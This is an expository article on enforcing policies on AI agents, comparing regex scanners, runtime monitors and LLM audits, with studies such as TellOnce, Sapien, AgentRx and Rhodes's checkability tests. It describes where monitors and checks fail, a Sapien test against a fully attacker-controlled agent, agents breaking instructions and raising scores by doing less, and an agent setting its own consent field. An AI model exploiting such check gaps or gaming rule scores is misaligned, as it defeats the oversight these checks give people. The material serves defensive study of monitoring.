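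Rice's theorem is therefore a poor reason to prefer an LLM audit to a regex scanner. It doesn't make policies unenforceable either. A check can return "unknown" or reject every program it can't verify. A team can also accept only programs written in a restricted, easy-to-check form, or ask for a proof with the code. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that checking a given proof is decidable.

The theorem does not apply to letters and reports, because they are not programs. *Grading the Graders* identifies other obstacles to checking these documents. The truth of a factual claim depends on the world outside the text, and some judgements, such as those of taste, have no agreed right answer.

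### What a monitor can enforce by watching a run

A check that monitors a running program has more information than one that reads its text, because it observes the steps the program actually takes. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that observes a single run and stops the program before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of such a rule appears within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

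"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block any attempt to send. Access control is also a safety property. "Every customer who pays must eventually receive the service" is not, because the service might still arrive however long the customer has waited.

Rules about information flow fail for another reason, which is that a single run does not show whether a program has broken them. Suppose a program must not reveal anything about an employee's salary, and it prints "approved". Whether that reveals anything depends on what the program would have printed for a different salary. A monitor could prevent the leak by blocking all output once the program has read the salary, but that would also block harmless output. ContextCov makes a similar trade-off when it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on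 every alternative.

To enforce a policy, a monitor must also be able to intervene. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. A hook that runs after a coding agent has edited a file can only observe that edit.

Even when a rule is enforceable in principle, someone has to translate it into exact conditions. Schneider points out that the rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including ones "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, the pattern `logger\..*email` misses some log calls because it doesn't recognise every way to write one.

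## Why a third group assigns each rule to a different kind of check

An organisation can use patterns to check some rules in its policy and language models to check others. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the disclosure went out on time by comparing two dates. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement, and a program might simply pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict. Using a language model to compare the dates would add seconds and expense to a simple subtraction.

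The third group would split this rule in two. A mechanical check takes little compute and gives consistent results, so it should handle every condition it can decide exactly. The language model would then judge only the conditions that require understanding the text.

Such a split could save model calls in a tool like AgentPex, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check records of the agent's conversations against them. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report in *Willful Disobedience* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke one rule 449 times in 140 customer-service conversations by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. A few lines of code could detect this, but AgentPex made about nine model calls per conversation, regardless of the rule.

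Sharma and colleagues propose that future tools explicitly separate the two classes of rule. Code would check for things like valid JSON (a common data format), and a model would check for things like subjective language. They did not build or test this design, and they credit the idea to an earlier system for diagnosing failed agent runs.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each rule has a condition that determines when it applies, and either a program or a model then checks it. For example, when a shopping agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, a program checked the number by counting the options in the shop's data. Given the resulting list of violations, a model found the step that caused the failure in 42.7% of failed retail runs, compared with 29.9% without the list.

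### How TellOnce decides what to do with a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules and gives each rule one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Which rules get it | What happens in later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | Rules that code can settle and that have no conditions or exceptions | Code checks the agent's work |
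| LLM check | Rules that need interpretation | A model compares the evidence with written criteria |
| Guidance only | Clear rules for which no check passed validation | The agent receives the rule, but nothing checks it |
| Inactive | Rules that remain ambiguous | The agent doesn't receive the rule |

The programmatic checks are narrow. They can require certain fields in a JSON reply, enforce a word limit or compare a field with a fixed value. A model instead checks the rule to preserve comments that explain a workaround. An agent may reword such a comment as long as it keeps the reason, and no pattern could list every acceptable rewording.

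ContextCov enforces the strictest reading of the ambiguous rule "Use pnpm", whereas TellOnce leaves a rule switched off if it can't establish what the user meant. Leaving the rule off avoids wrong blocks, but it also means the rule isn't enforced.

TellOnce tests every check before activating it. The model that writes the check also writes three to nine labelled cases, which include compliant work, violations and situations where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the same cases without seeing the intended labels, and TellOnce rejects the check if any labels differ. Finally, TellOnce runs the check on every case and activates it only if all the verdicts are right. The pattern `log.*email` would fail if one of the cases were a comment stating the rule.

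GPT-6 Luna both wrote and reviewed the test cases, so a faulty check could pass if the model misread a rule the same way both times.

### What the trials of TellOnce found

Zhou and colleagues tried the sorting step on 31 rules. They considered 19 impossible to check from the available evidence, and TellOnce correctly wrote no check for any of them. Of the 12 checkable rules, only 8 got a check that passed all its cases, so the strict entry test left the other 4 unenforced.

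In a separate test of the LLM checks, with six rules and 48 artefacts, the model caught 23 of 24 violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 compliant artefacts. Its precision was 92%, but half the artefacts contained violations. If only 5% did, the same error rates would give a precision of about 38%.

In the main trial, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase and then stayed silent while the agents worked on new tasks. The table shows the share of test questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's rules. ClawArena and MemoryArena are sets of agent tasks, and the MemoryArena tasks used here were all travel planning.

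| Model | ClawArena, relevant rules as text | ClawArena, full TellOnce | MemoryArena, relevant rules as text | MemoryArena, full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.8% | 34.7% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 39.2% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 68.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Checking cut violations by 15 to 16 percentage points on ClawArena but by less than 3 on the travel tasks, where agents already followed most rules. The agents' task scores hardly changed.

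These results are clearer evidence for checking rules than for assigning them to different kinds of check. No version of TellOnce in the trial sent every rule to a language model, so the trial can't show whether the programmatic checks added anything. GPT-6 Luna both ran the LLM checks and scored the final results, so a violation it missed in both roles would have counted as compliance.

### A yes/no question inside a mechanical policy

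Sapien (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, combines the two kinds of check within a single decision. It controls which tools an agent may call. Before the agent starts work, a language model writes a policy based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is a regular expression that matches sequences of tool calls instead of characters and can include conditions written in code.

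Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file called `notes.md` and email the summary to Alice. The mechanical part of the policy lets the agent read that file and then send one email to Alice's address. Code can't determine whether the email is a faithful summary, so Sapien uses a language model for that one check and requires a yes or no answer. The model receives only the file and the draft email, which gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions.

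The email must satisfy the mechanical conditions, and the model must also approve it. The model's approval therefore can't permit an action that the mechanical conditions forbid. An attacker who tricks the model into approving the email may get a misleading summary sent to Alice, but can't get it sent to anyone else.

The question can therefore only make the policy stricter, possibly too strict. In one test, a model's check rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system had stored the order as a one-time payment.

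Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien against an attacker who fully controlled the agent. They assumed that every yes/no question got a yes, so only the mechanical conditions could block an attack. Sapien still blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on a set of short tasks, depending on the model that wrote the policies. On longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task needed, it blocked about 65% of 212 attacks in the largest test. More than 80% of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, such as what a message said. How many more attacks the questions would block in practice has not been measured.

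### The arithmetic of combining two checks

A team may also run two imperfect checks on the same rule. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 artefacts break a rule, and the scanner has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The team now adds an LLM audit with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. We assume for now that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one check on an artefact doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

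If one objection is enough for a flag, a violation escapes only when both checks miss it:

recall = 1 − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.88

false-positive rate = 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

If a flag requires both checks to object, the rates multiply directly:

recall = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

false-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

| Arrangement | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 30 | about 48 | 39% |
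| Audit alone | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Flag when either objects | 44 | about 138 | 24% |
| Flag only when both object | 21 | about 5 | 82% |

Sapien's yes/no questions work like the third row because a single refusal stops the action. Each extra question can catch more violations but also block more legitimate work, which is a good reason to ask few of them.

Adding a second check can also make things worse. Suppose a rule limits the size of a file, and a mechanical check applies it without error. If the same audit can also flag files, it adds 95 false alarms and catches nothing new. If both checks must flag a file for it to be caught, 15 of the 50 violations get through. This is a strong reason to assign each rule to a check instead of running every check on every rule.

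### What happens when both checks make the same mistakes

The scanner misses 20 of the 50 violations and the audit misses 15. If their errors are independent, an average of 6 violations get past both. The more their misses overlap, the less the second check helps.

| Violations that both checks miss | Caught when either objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent errors) | 44 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.80 |
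| 15 (the audit misses only what the scanner also misses) | 35 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the scanner and the audit together catch no more than the audit alone. If the audit also raises every false alarm the scanner raises, flagging an item when either check flags it gives the same results as the audit alone, and flagging it only when both do gives the same results as the scanner alone.

Two checks are likely to make the same mistakes when they lack the same information, for example when each reads only the log call that the shop and the helpdesk share.

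Rhodes measured a similar effect among language models. Four models judged whether a fixed procedure could check each rule, and Rhodes kept the rules that all four called checkable. These unanimous verdicts were correct 97% of the time on regulatory text, where the models tended to err in opposite directions, but only 83% of the time on a credit agent's rules, where they erred in the same direction. A regex and a language model work very differently, so their errors may overlap less, but a team can find out only by running both on artefacts with known answers.

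How a team connects the checks can also create overlap. An audit that receives the scanner's flags is no longer independent of the scanner. Barke and colleagues describe a run that failed because of a faulty database endpoint. Most of the violations listed for the model concerned the choice of query and cluster, which pointed it towards the wrong kind of failure. The lists still helped on average in the retail tasks, so sharing flags may be worthwhile, but the multiplication above doesn't apply when flags are shared.

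### Which arrangement suits blocking and which suits review

Blocking an artefact only when both checks flag it makes sense when wrong blocks do a lot of harm. In the example, this stops about 26 artefacts, 21 of which break the rule. It also keeps the audit small, because the audit only has to cover the roughly 78 artefacts that the scanner flags, much as Red Hat has used a language model to triage scanner findings. But 29 of the 50 violations get through, so it can't be the only safeguard for an important rule.

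Flagging an artefact when either check reports a violation suits a periodic review, because a reviewer reads about 182 artefacts instead of 1,000 and finds 44 of the 50 violations. The same arrangement used as a gate would stop about three compliant artefacts for every violation. That might be acceptable for a leaked password, if somebody is available to release the artefacts stopped by mistake.

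A team can use both arrangements at once. It could block the 26 artefacts that both checks flag and send the other 156 to a reviewer, who would find 23 more violations but would also have to read 133 false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn that reporting every minor deviation alongside serious ones can cause alert fatigue, and they suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates.

### The costs of sorting rules

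Somebody has to sort the rules correctly, and it is far from clear that language models can do it. If a rule that needs judgement goes to a program, violations may pass unnoticed because the program reports no problems. If a rule that a program could check goes to a model, Rhodes describes the harm as an unnecessary model call each time. A model can also get an easy rule wrong, but when there is doubt about where a rule belongs, a model or a person is usually the safer choice.

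Two kinds of check also take more work to maintain than one. When a policy changes, somebody may have to revise a pattern, a model's criteria and the labelled cases that test them. Running costs can also rise. Diagnosing a failed run cost $0.18 with the cheaper version of AgentRx, compared with $0.05 for a model working alone. About 81% of the $0.18 was spent on generating the rules to check.

A single rule can also fall into both categories. Sharma and colleagues note that their tool may treat the ban on writing to a customer and calling a tool in the same message as both a workflow rule and an output rule. One mistake then counts twice and makes the agent look worse than it is.

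A team with a dozen rules and a few artefacts a week may spend less by having a person or a model read everything than by sorting the rules. The case for sorting is much stronger when an organisation checks thousands of artefacts against the same rules, because it writes each mechanical check once and saves a model call every time the check runs.

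## How much of a written policy can be turned into a mechanical check

Dividing rules between programs and language models is worthwhile only if programs can check a good share of them. People who favour mechanical checks expect that share to be large, while those who favour LLM audits expect it to be small. Published figures range from about 4% to 83%, but the studies counted different things.

### How 1,759 project rules became 823 programs

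*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses the rules that 12 open-source Python projects, including Django and SymPy, publish for contributors. Claude Opus 5 split the projects' documentation into 1,759 single rules. It kept a rule only if an agent's work would show whether the agent had followed it, and if a violation could be described exactly, without words like "reasonably" or "appropriate". The model also dropped duplicates and rules about things the experiment never produced, such as replies to a reviewer. That left 989 rules.

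Of these, 823 were mandatory and 166 were recommendations, which got no checker even where a program could easily have measured compliance. SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters and Django to 72, but only SymPy's limit got a checker because Django's documentation lets contributors deviate. A check that can only pass or fail a commit would report every permitted exception as a violation. A team could still use the character count to print a warning.

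All 823 mandatory rules became Python programs, 43 lines long on average. The filters had already removed the vague rules, so these programs cover only 47% of the original 1,759 rules.

Each program begins with a precondition, which picks out the things the rule applies to, such as every commit the agent made or every test file it added. A second part then checks each one against the rule. If the precondition finds nothing, such as when a rule covers the naming of test files and the agent added none, the program returns "inapplicable" rather than a pass, because the agent has neither followed nor broken the rule.

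This distinction makes it harder for an agent to raise its score by doing less, but doesn't prevent it entirely. Dang and colleagues describe a one-line commit that passes all 6 of the rules that apply to it, and a fuller submission that passes 23 of 24. The one-line commit scores higher, at 100% against 96%, so they report how many rules applied alongside how many the agent followed.

A checker can also return no verdict when it lacks evidence, for instance because a file doesn't parse. This happened often with general code-quality rules, many of which needed a tool or a test run in the full project environment. Checkers returned a verdict in only 27% of the cases where such a rule applied.

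Of the 823 programs, 294 determine exactly whether the agent followed their rule. The other 529 look for a visible sign that it did. For example, Django requires commit subject lines to be in the past tense, so the check looks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. The check agreed with a human-style reading of the verb on 99.6% of 3,661 commits.

Another approximate check captures much less of its rule. The astropy project writes "astropy" for its software package and "Astropy" for the project as a whole. The check accepts either spelling anywhere because it cannot detect whether a sentence refers to the package or the project. It can catch "AstroPy", but not "astropy" used for the project or "Astropy" used for the package. This rule and the previous one count equally towards the 823.

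Dang and colleagues estimate that 87% of all the programs encode their rule correctly, based on two software engineers' review of 150 of them. The most common fault was a precondition that was too broad. Neither engineer maintained any of the projects, and they judged only whether each program matched its rule, not whether the model had been right to treat the rule as checkable.

The finished checkers then scored four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 bug fixes. Agents that received a link to the project's documentation followed between 52% and 64% of the applicable rules, and they tried to open the link in only 29% of those runs. Agents that had to read the rules in a local file followed between 57% and 71% of the applicable rules. Counting only the exact checks changed these rates by at most 4.7 percentage points, so the rough checks do not explain the violations.

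### Rules that leave a trace

A broader survey in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure. It covered the instruction files of 64 popular repositories, mostly AI-agent projects, and found 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 told the agent to do or not do something. The paper then sorts these rules by what a check would have to observe.

| What a check would have to observe | Share of rules | Example |
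|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or output style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| The order of several events, or where data flows | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The last three groups make up the 83%. These categories overlap with ContextCov's four domains, but here nobody wrote a check for each rule to see whether it would work.

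Many rules also leave out information that a check would need. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't name the command that runs the tests. Of the 1,127 rules in the last three groups, only 26.4% (about 298 rules, or 22% of all 1,361) named every command, path and pattern. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update.

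A ready-made set of checks sold to every project could therefore cover at most about a fifth of these rules. A team that writes its own checks can cover more, because it knows which command runs its tests.

The categories are debatable. Zheng and colleagues give "please write comments for each function" as an example of a rule about meaning, yet a syntax-tree check can find functions that have no comment. A rule about the contents of a file, meanwhile, may take judgement to apply. Language models assigned the labels, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. The researchers also built an enforcement tool and use the survey to help make the case for it.

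### A clinical policy with 56 items

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a written policy into Cedar, a language from Amazon in which each rule permits or forbids an action. The policy was for an AI agent that handles medical records, and GPT-5.2, not a hospital, had drafted it for an earlier study. One model wrote the Cedar rules, a program checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model compared them with the original text.

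The paper gives no total for the items that survived, but the published rule files cover 17 of the policy's 56 items, or 30%. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules. They dealt with matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning. Elsewhere the paper counts 88 rules in the same policy, so the share depends partly on how finely one divides the text.

One item that survived requires a new record to identify its subject as `Patient/` followed by the patient's identifier. The Cedar rule looks for `Patient/` in the right place in the request text, which a regex could do equally well.

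The rule that the agent must not assume or fill in missing details, for example, could not be turned into a mechanical check. The agent's request may contain a dose, but nothing in it shows whether the doctor stated that dose or the agent made it up.

Other items could be checked mechanically only in an altered form. "Retrieve only what's needed" became a ban on asking for more than 50 results at once. This limit still allows an agent that needs one result to ask for 40, and it prevents an agent that needs 60 from asking for them together. Mondl and colleagues call the limit a heuristic and note that legitimate queries in their data rarely needed more than 10.

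A similar substitution is harder to see in the item on urgent orders, which lets the agent mark an order as urgent only if the user asked for that. The Cedar rule is written in a formal language and checks a yes/no value exactly, but another program sets that value by searching the user's messages for words such as "hurry" and "asap". If a doctor expresses the urgency in words that are not on the list, the rule blocks a legitimate order.

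### Why the shares differ

| Study | Source of the rules | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Instruction files for agents | 83% | Rules that concern files or system events |
| Dang and colleagues | Guides for contributors | 47% | Rules that passed the filters and got a program |
| Mondl and colleagues | An invented clinical policy | 30% | Items with at least one Cedar rule |
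| Yan | Security rules in CLAUDE.md files | 4.4% | Rules that a built-in control can apply strictly |

Part of the gap comes from the kinds of rules each policy contains. Contributor guides have many rules about file names, formats and commit messages, while a clinical policy has more about what the agent should say and when it should stop to ask.

The filters also affect the figures. If Dang and colleagues had counted only the rules left after filtering, they would have reported that 100% had a checker. More than 47% of the original rules could have been checked, because the 936 without a checker include duplicates and recommendations that a program could have measured.

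The studies also allowed different kinds of check. The 823 programs could parse code, compare files before and after a change, and search a record of the agent's commands. A Cedar rule has access to one proposed request and some facts about the session, and the controls that Yan counted match only commands and file paths. A check can use a precondition to handle a rule that applies only sometimes, but TellOnce uses programmatic checks only for rules without conditions or exceptions.

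These studies do not measure the share of a policy that a regex alone can enforce. Dang and colleagues list text patterns as one technique among several but do not say how many of their programs use only text patterns. For any given set of rules, a regex can check no more than programs in general can.

### Who decides whether a program can check a rule

In the study of contributor guides, a language model decided which rules were checkable. Rhodes tested how well Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B make that decision by giving each model one condition at a time. The 832 conditions included passages from the EU AI Act, the rules of a working credit agent, and guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

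The models almost always agreed on obvious cases. Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the obvious cases but between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 conditions from regulations. GPT-4o classified 41 of those conditions as checkable, while Llama classified 145 that way.

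The order reversed on the credit agent's 73 conditions, where GPT-4o classified 62 as checkable and Llama classified 48. A team that chose GPT-4o for its caution on regulations would have been using the least cautious of the four models on its agent's rules.

When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 99% of the time on invented rules with known answers, 97% on regulations and 83% on the credit agent's rules. However, another language model supplied the reference answers for the regulations, and the four models unanimously identified only 21% of the regulatory conditions that a program could check. For the credit agent, they were wrong about 7 of the 41 conditions they all called checkable, and calling all of the agent's conditions checkable would have been right 67% of the time.

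One rule forbade the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can read that field, but it can't tell from the value whether the customer consented, because the agent writes the field.

More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. With a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed more often on the regulations, but they were right on only 58% of the 71 conditions where they newly agreed. Answering "checkable" every time would have been right on 75% of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so current models may do better. Rhodes added one small reasoning model, which did worse on the credit agent's rules.

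Rhodes's remedy, called COVER, is to write the check and test it before trusting anyone's opinion that a check is possible. A model fills in named facts from a record of the agent's actions, and code applies a fixed rule to them. The check then has to pass four tests:

- The code must do more than repeat a single answer that the model has filled in.
- The facts must come from fields that the agent cannot write.
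- Changing one of those facts must be able to change the verdict.
- Rewording the record without changing its meaning must leave the verdict the same.

A check that reads `customer_consent_logged` would fail the second test. The third test is the intervention, in which someone deliberately changes a date or an amount and sees whether the check responds.

In a trial with 36 invented records, COVER accepted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions and was wrong about 3 of them. Its precision of 85% was barely better than the 83% from unanimous agreement among models, and it covered half as many conditions. Rhodes acknowledges that COVER fell short of its goal.

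Repeating the same reading doesn't expose the remaining errors. One check reduced to `not agent_gave_restructuring_advice`, which leaves the whole judgement to the model that fills in that fact. The model returned the same answer every time. A check can also pass all four tests and still cover only part of its rule. Rhodes found one that covered only one of its rule's three clauses.

### How a condition gets lost

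When a translation into code leaves out part of a policy, the missing part is often a short qualifier. Suppose a clinic's policy is "Patients may view their own records", and the code leaves out "their own" and allows any user with the role "patient" to view any record. The code runs without an error, but patients can open each other's files.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), a paper by two Apple researchers, measures how often a language model loses conditions when it translates access rules into Rego, the language that Open Policy Agent uses. With a single prompt, the model lost the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that had one. The paper also describes translations in which "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.

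The paper's system makes the model fill in separate fields for the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose before it writes any code. Fixed programs then look for missing conditions and other common faults. The system kept every ownership condition and produced code that passed every check for 50.3% of the 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

That is a large improvement, but half the statements still failed. Passing the tests doesn't prove the code matches the policy, because the system also generates the tests. If it misses a condition when it first reads the sentence, both the code and the tests could omit it.

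### One rule translated three ways

A software firm has the rule "Code examples in our documentation must use only example.com for email addresses." The domain example.com is reserved for examples, so a reader who copies the code won't send mail to a real person. Three programmers each write a mechanical check for this rule.

The first searches every page for `@gmail\.com`. This is too narrow, because it covers only one of the domains that the rule forbids.

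The second searches every page for `\w@(?!example\.com)`, which matches an address at any domain that does not begin with example.com. This is too broad because the programmer left out the policy's restriction to code examples.

The third check uses the same pattern but first extracts the code examples from the page and searches only those. It is adequate but not perfect.

| Text on the page | Does it break the rule? | First check | Second check | Third check |
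|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a code example: `send_receipt("anna@outlook.com")` | yes | passes it | flags it | flags it |
| In the page footer: `Write to help@ourshop.com` | no | passes it | flags it | passes it |
| In a code example: `git clone git@github.com:ourshop/app.git` | no | passes it | flags it | flags it |

The Outlook address shows a fault in the first check, and the footer shows one in the second. The third check still wrongly flags `git@github.com` in the last line, which is part of a repository's location and not anyone's email address. The firm could add an exception or accept an occasional false alarm.

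If the firm had tested only code examples containing `anna@gmail.com` and `anna@example.com`, all three checks would have given the right answer for both. To tell the checks apart, somebody had to think of another mail provider and remember that the documentation also contains the firm's own address.

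## How often scanners are wrong on generated code and documents

Even the best of the three checks for the example.com rule raised a false alarm. A team can find such errors only by comparing the scanner's verdicts with the artefacts. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* makes that comparison for a plain regex scorer and code from Claude models. Its author works at Vanta, which sells compliance software and may benefit if teams distrust simple text patterns. Vanta also released an instruction file meant to prevent the faults the study found. But it published every generated program and score, so outsiders can rescore the code.

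### Three raters and 216 judgements

SOC 2 is a standard that auditors use to assess how a company protects its customers' data. It sets objectives but lets the company choose the technical means, so the researchers wrote their own checklist for each programming task. Each checklist had 12 to 15 yes/no items, such as whether the code encrypts stored files, and was fixed before any model wrote code. Another auditor might have chosen different items, so the study measures errors against one reading of SOC 2.

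There were four tasks:

- a command-line tool that uploads files to Amazon's S3 storage
- a login service
- a database set up in Terraform, a language for describing computing infrastructure
- a program that accepts uploaded files along with people's names and email addresses

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did each task twice. The first prompt didn't mention security. The second added one sentence saying the data was sensitive and SOC 2 applied. This produced 16 programs and 216 yes/no judgements. Claude Opus 5 came out during the study and wrote eight more programs, which the researchers scored separately.

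The regex scorer and a language model each judged all 216 items. The language model received only the code and the checklist, without the name of the model that had written the program or the scorer's verdict. Human reviewers then checked every item the scorer had failed, but checked items it had passed only if the language model's verdict differed.

| Rater | Items judged satisfied, out of 216 | Average difference from the human score, per program |
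|---|---|---|
| Regex scorer | 157 | −0.75 |
| Language model | 172 | +0.19 |
| Human reviewers | 169 | – |

Totals can hide errors because a wrong pass cancels out a wrong fail. The scorer and the language model disagreed on 27 items, but their totals differed by only 15 because the scorer gave the lower mark on 21 items and the higher mark on 6.

The scorer marked 59 items as fails, and human reviewers passed 12 more items than the scorer did. At least 12 of the 59 fails were therefore wrong, so the precision of the scorer's fails was at most about 80%.

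That precision probably depended on the prompt. The human scores imply that 39 of 108 items were missing from the programs written without the SOC 2 sentence, and 8 of 108 from those written with it. If the scorer caught every missing item and wrongly failed 7% of the satisfied ones in both groups, its precision would be about 89% in the first group and 53% in the second. When a team improves its prompts, a larger share of its scanner's flags may therefore be wrong, even if the scanner stays the same.

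### Why the scorer failed sound code

Many of the errors occurred because the text didn't contain the value the pattern was looking for. One Terraform program set the number of days to keep backups like this:

`backup_retention_period = var.backup_retention_days`

The variable defaulted to 30 days, and the program rejected any value below 7. This met the requirement, but the scorer failed the item because its pattern required a number after the equals sign.

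In another case, the scorer wrongly reported that a database was open to the internet. It matched the address range `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers the whole internet and which a database should not accept connections from. But the match was inside a guard that rejected any attempt to allow that range. The scorer also matched the README file, where the model had explained the guard. The only rule that used the range was for outgoing traffic.

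A pattern meant to detect weak password hashing flagged SHA-256 in a function that hashed random session tokens, for which SHA-256 is adequate. The same file hashed its passwords with scrypt, which is much stronger for that purpose. Another pattern checked for a function that cleans up uploaded filenames. It failed a program that didn't need one because the program stored each file under a random identifier.

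Some of these errors are easy to fix. Four flags came from a copy of third-party libraries in one program's folder, and a team could exclude that folder. Checking the backup setting correctly requires a tool that can look up the variable. That program contained the evidence needed to check the setting, whereas no scanner can tell the shop and helpdesk programs apart using only the file they share. The researchers recommend checking a parsed version of the code or the output of `terraform plan`, which shows the values Terraform would use.

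The same weakness can also hide a violation. In one of the Opus 5 programs, the `skip_final_snapshot` setting determined whether someone could delete the database without saving a final copy. A conditional made it true everywhere except in production. The default environment was "dev", so anyone who deleted the database under the default settings would lose its data. The scorer looked for the literal text `= true`, didn't find it and passed the program.

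It is debatable whether this was a serious fault, since production was safe, Opus 5 had documented the behaviour, and some teams want disposable test databases. But the scorer passed the program without checking any of this.

### Faults that were missing from the list

Besides the checklists, the scorer used the list of four insecure acts described earlier. All ten flags it raised from this list were false, and several pointed to code that defended against the act. These were matching errors, in which a rule existed but the pattern applied it wrongly.

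The researchers found three defects after adding five more classes of insecure act. These were a different problem, since the scorer had passed them for lack of a rule that covered them.

According to the paper's introduction, these defects affected three programs, but the paper's detailed list places them in two, both written for the upload task without the SOC 2 sentence. Both programs let anyone download documents. One also had the debugging console, and the other had a page that returned every stored name and email address.

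Adding a rule fixes some gaps much better than others. A regex can easily find `debug=True`, the setting that turned on the debugging console. The downloads were unprotected because the code didn't check who the user was. A regex can find the download function, but it would also have to establish that neither the function nor the code that calls it makes this check. A rule for this would probably fill the gap in the list but introduce matching errors.

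The researchers chose the five new classes about two weeks after the first scoring, when they had already read the programs. They took the classes from a list of prohibitions generated from an organisation's SOC 2 controls. The result shows that the first list was incomplete, but not how many defects a longer list written in advance would have caught.

A rule can also go out of date. The S3 checklist required code that turns on encryption, but Amazon has encrypted all new storage buckets by default since January 2023. A scanner that flags a program for lacking that code applies its rule correctly, but the flag no longer means the data is unencrypted. Giving credit for this default and a similar one that blocks public access raises the S3 score under the plain prompt from 7 to 9 out of 15.

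### What the partial human check leaves unknown

The scorer passed 157 items, and the language model gave a different verdict on 6 of them. No human reviewer checked the other 151, so if both wrongly passed an item, the error remained in the human total.

The database that could lose its data shows that such errors are possible. The researchers found this one only because they rechecked the passes as well as the fails in the Opus 5 programs. They did not recheck the 151 passes in the original 16 programs. If 10 of those were wrong, for example, there would be 57 violations instead of 47, and the scorer's recall would be at most 82%.

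The sample is also small. Each model wrote one program per task and prompt, and another run would have produced different code. The researchers did not test established tools such as Checkov or tfsec. Their results are good evidence of how text patterns fail, but only weakly indicate how often a well-maintained scanner fails.

### Whether better rules close the gap

*SecReason* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) tested Semgrep's standard published rules. Semgrep parses code, which gives it advantages over a regex scanner. Six open-weight models attempted 173 programming tasks and produced 888 working programs. The researchers ran security tests against each program, rather than relying on reviewers' opinions, and found that 324 were vulnerable.

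| Rules | Types of weakness covered | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's standard rules | 13 of 20 | 59.8% | 36.7% |
| Rules calibrated on these tasks | 20 of 20 | 98.2% | 99.7% |

The standard rules caught about 119 of the vulnerable programs, missed about 205, and flagged roughly 80 secure ones. More than a third of the programs were vulnerable, which raised the precision (the share of flagged programs that were vulnerable). If only 5% had been vulnerable, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 12%.

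Seven types of weakness had no rule, which explains some of the missed programs. But more rules do not guarantee better results. Han and colleagues also ran the standard rules on a separate collection of 2,878 code samples, half of them vulnerable.

| Language | Standard rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 425 | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| JavaScript | 252 | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| Java | 132 | 82.8% | 10.5% |
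| C | 17 | 61.5% | 26.0% |

The 17 rules for C had better recall than the 252 for JavaScript. Many of the samples were incomplete code, which Semgrep often couldn't parse, so recall would probably be higher on finished programs.

The calibrated rules seem to solve the problem. An LLM agent wrote these new Semgrep rules after studying the programs that two of the six models had written. In what looks like a fair test, the rules caught 188 of the 189 vulnerable programs from the other four models.

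However, all six models had worked on the same 173 tasks. Two programs that solve the same task are likely to use similar functions and contain similar mistakes, so a rule based on one model's error may also catch another's. Han and colleagues checked this by making rules from a random half of the tasks. Recall was 97.0% on that half but 7.0% on the other, far below the standard rules' 36.7% across all the tasks. They conclude that the calibrated rules detect faults in the collection they came from, not vulnerabilities in general.

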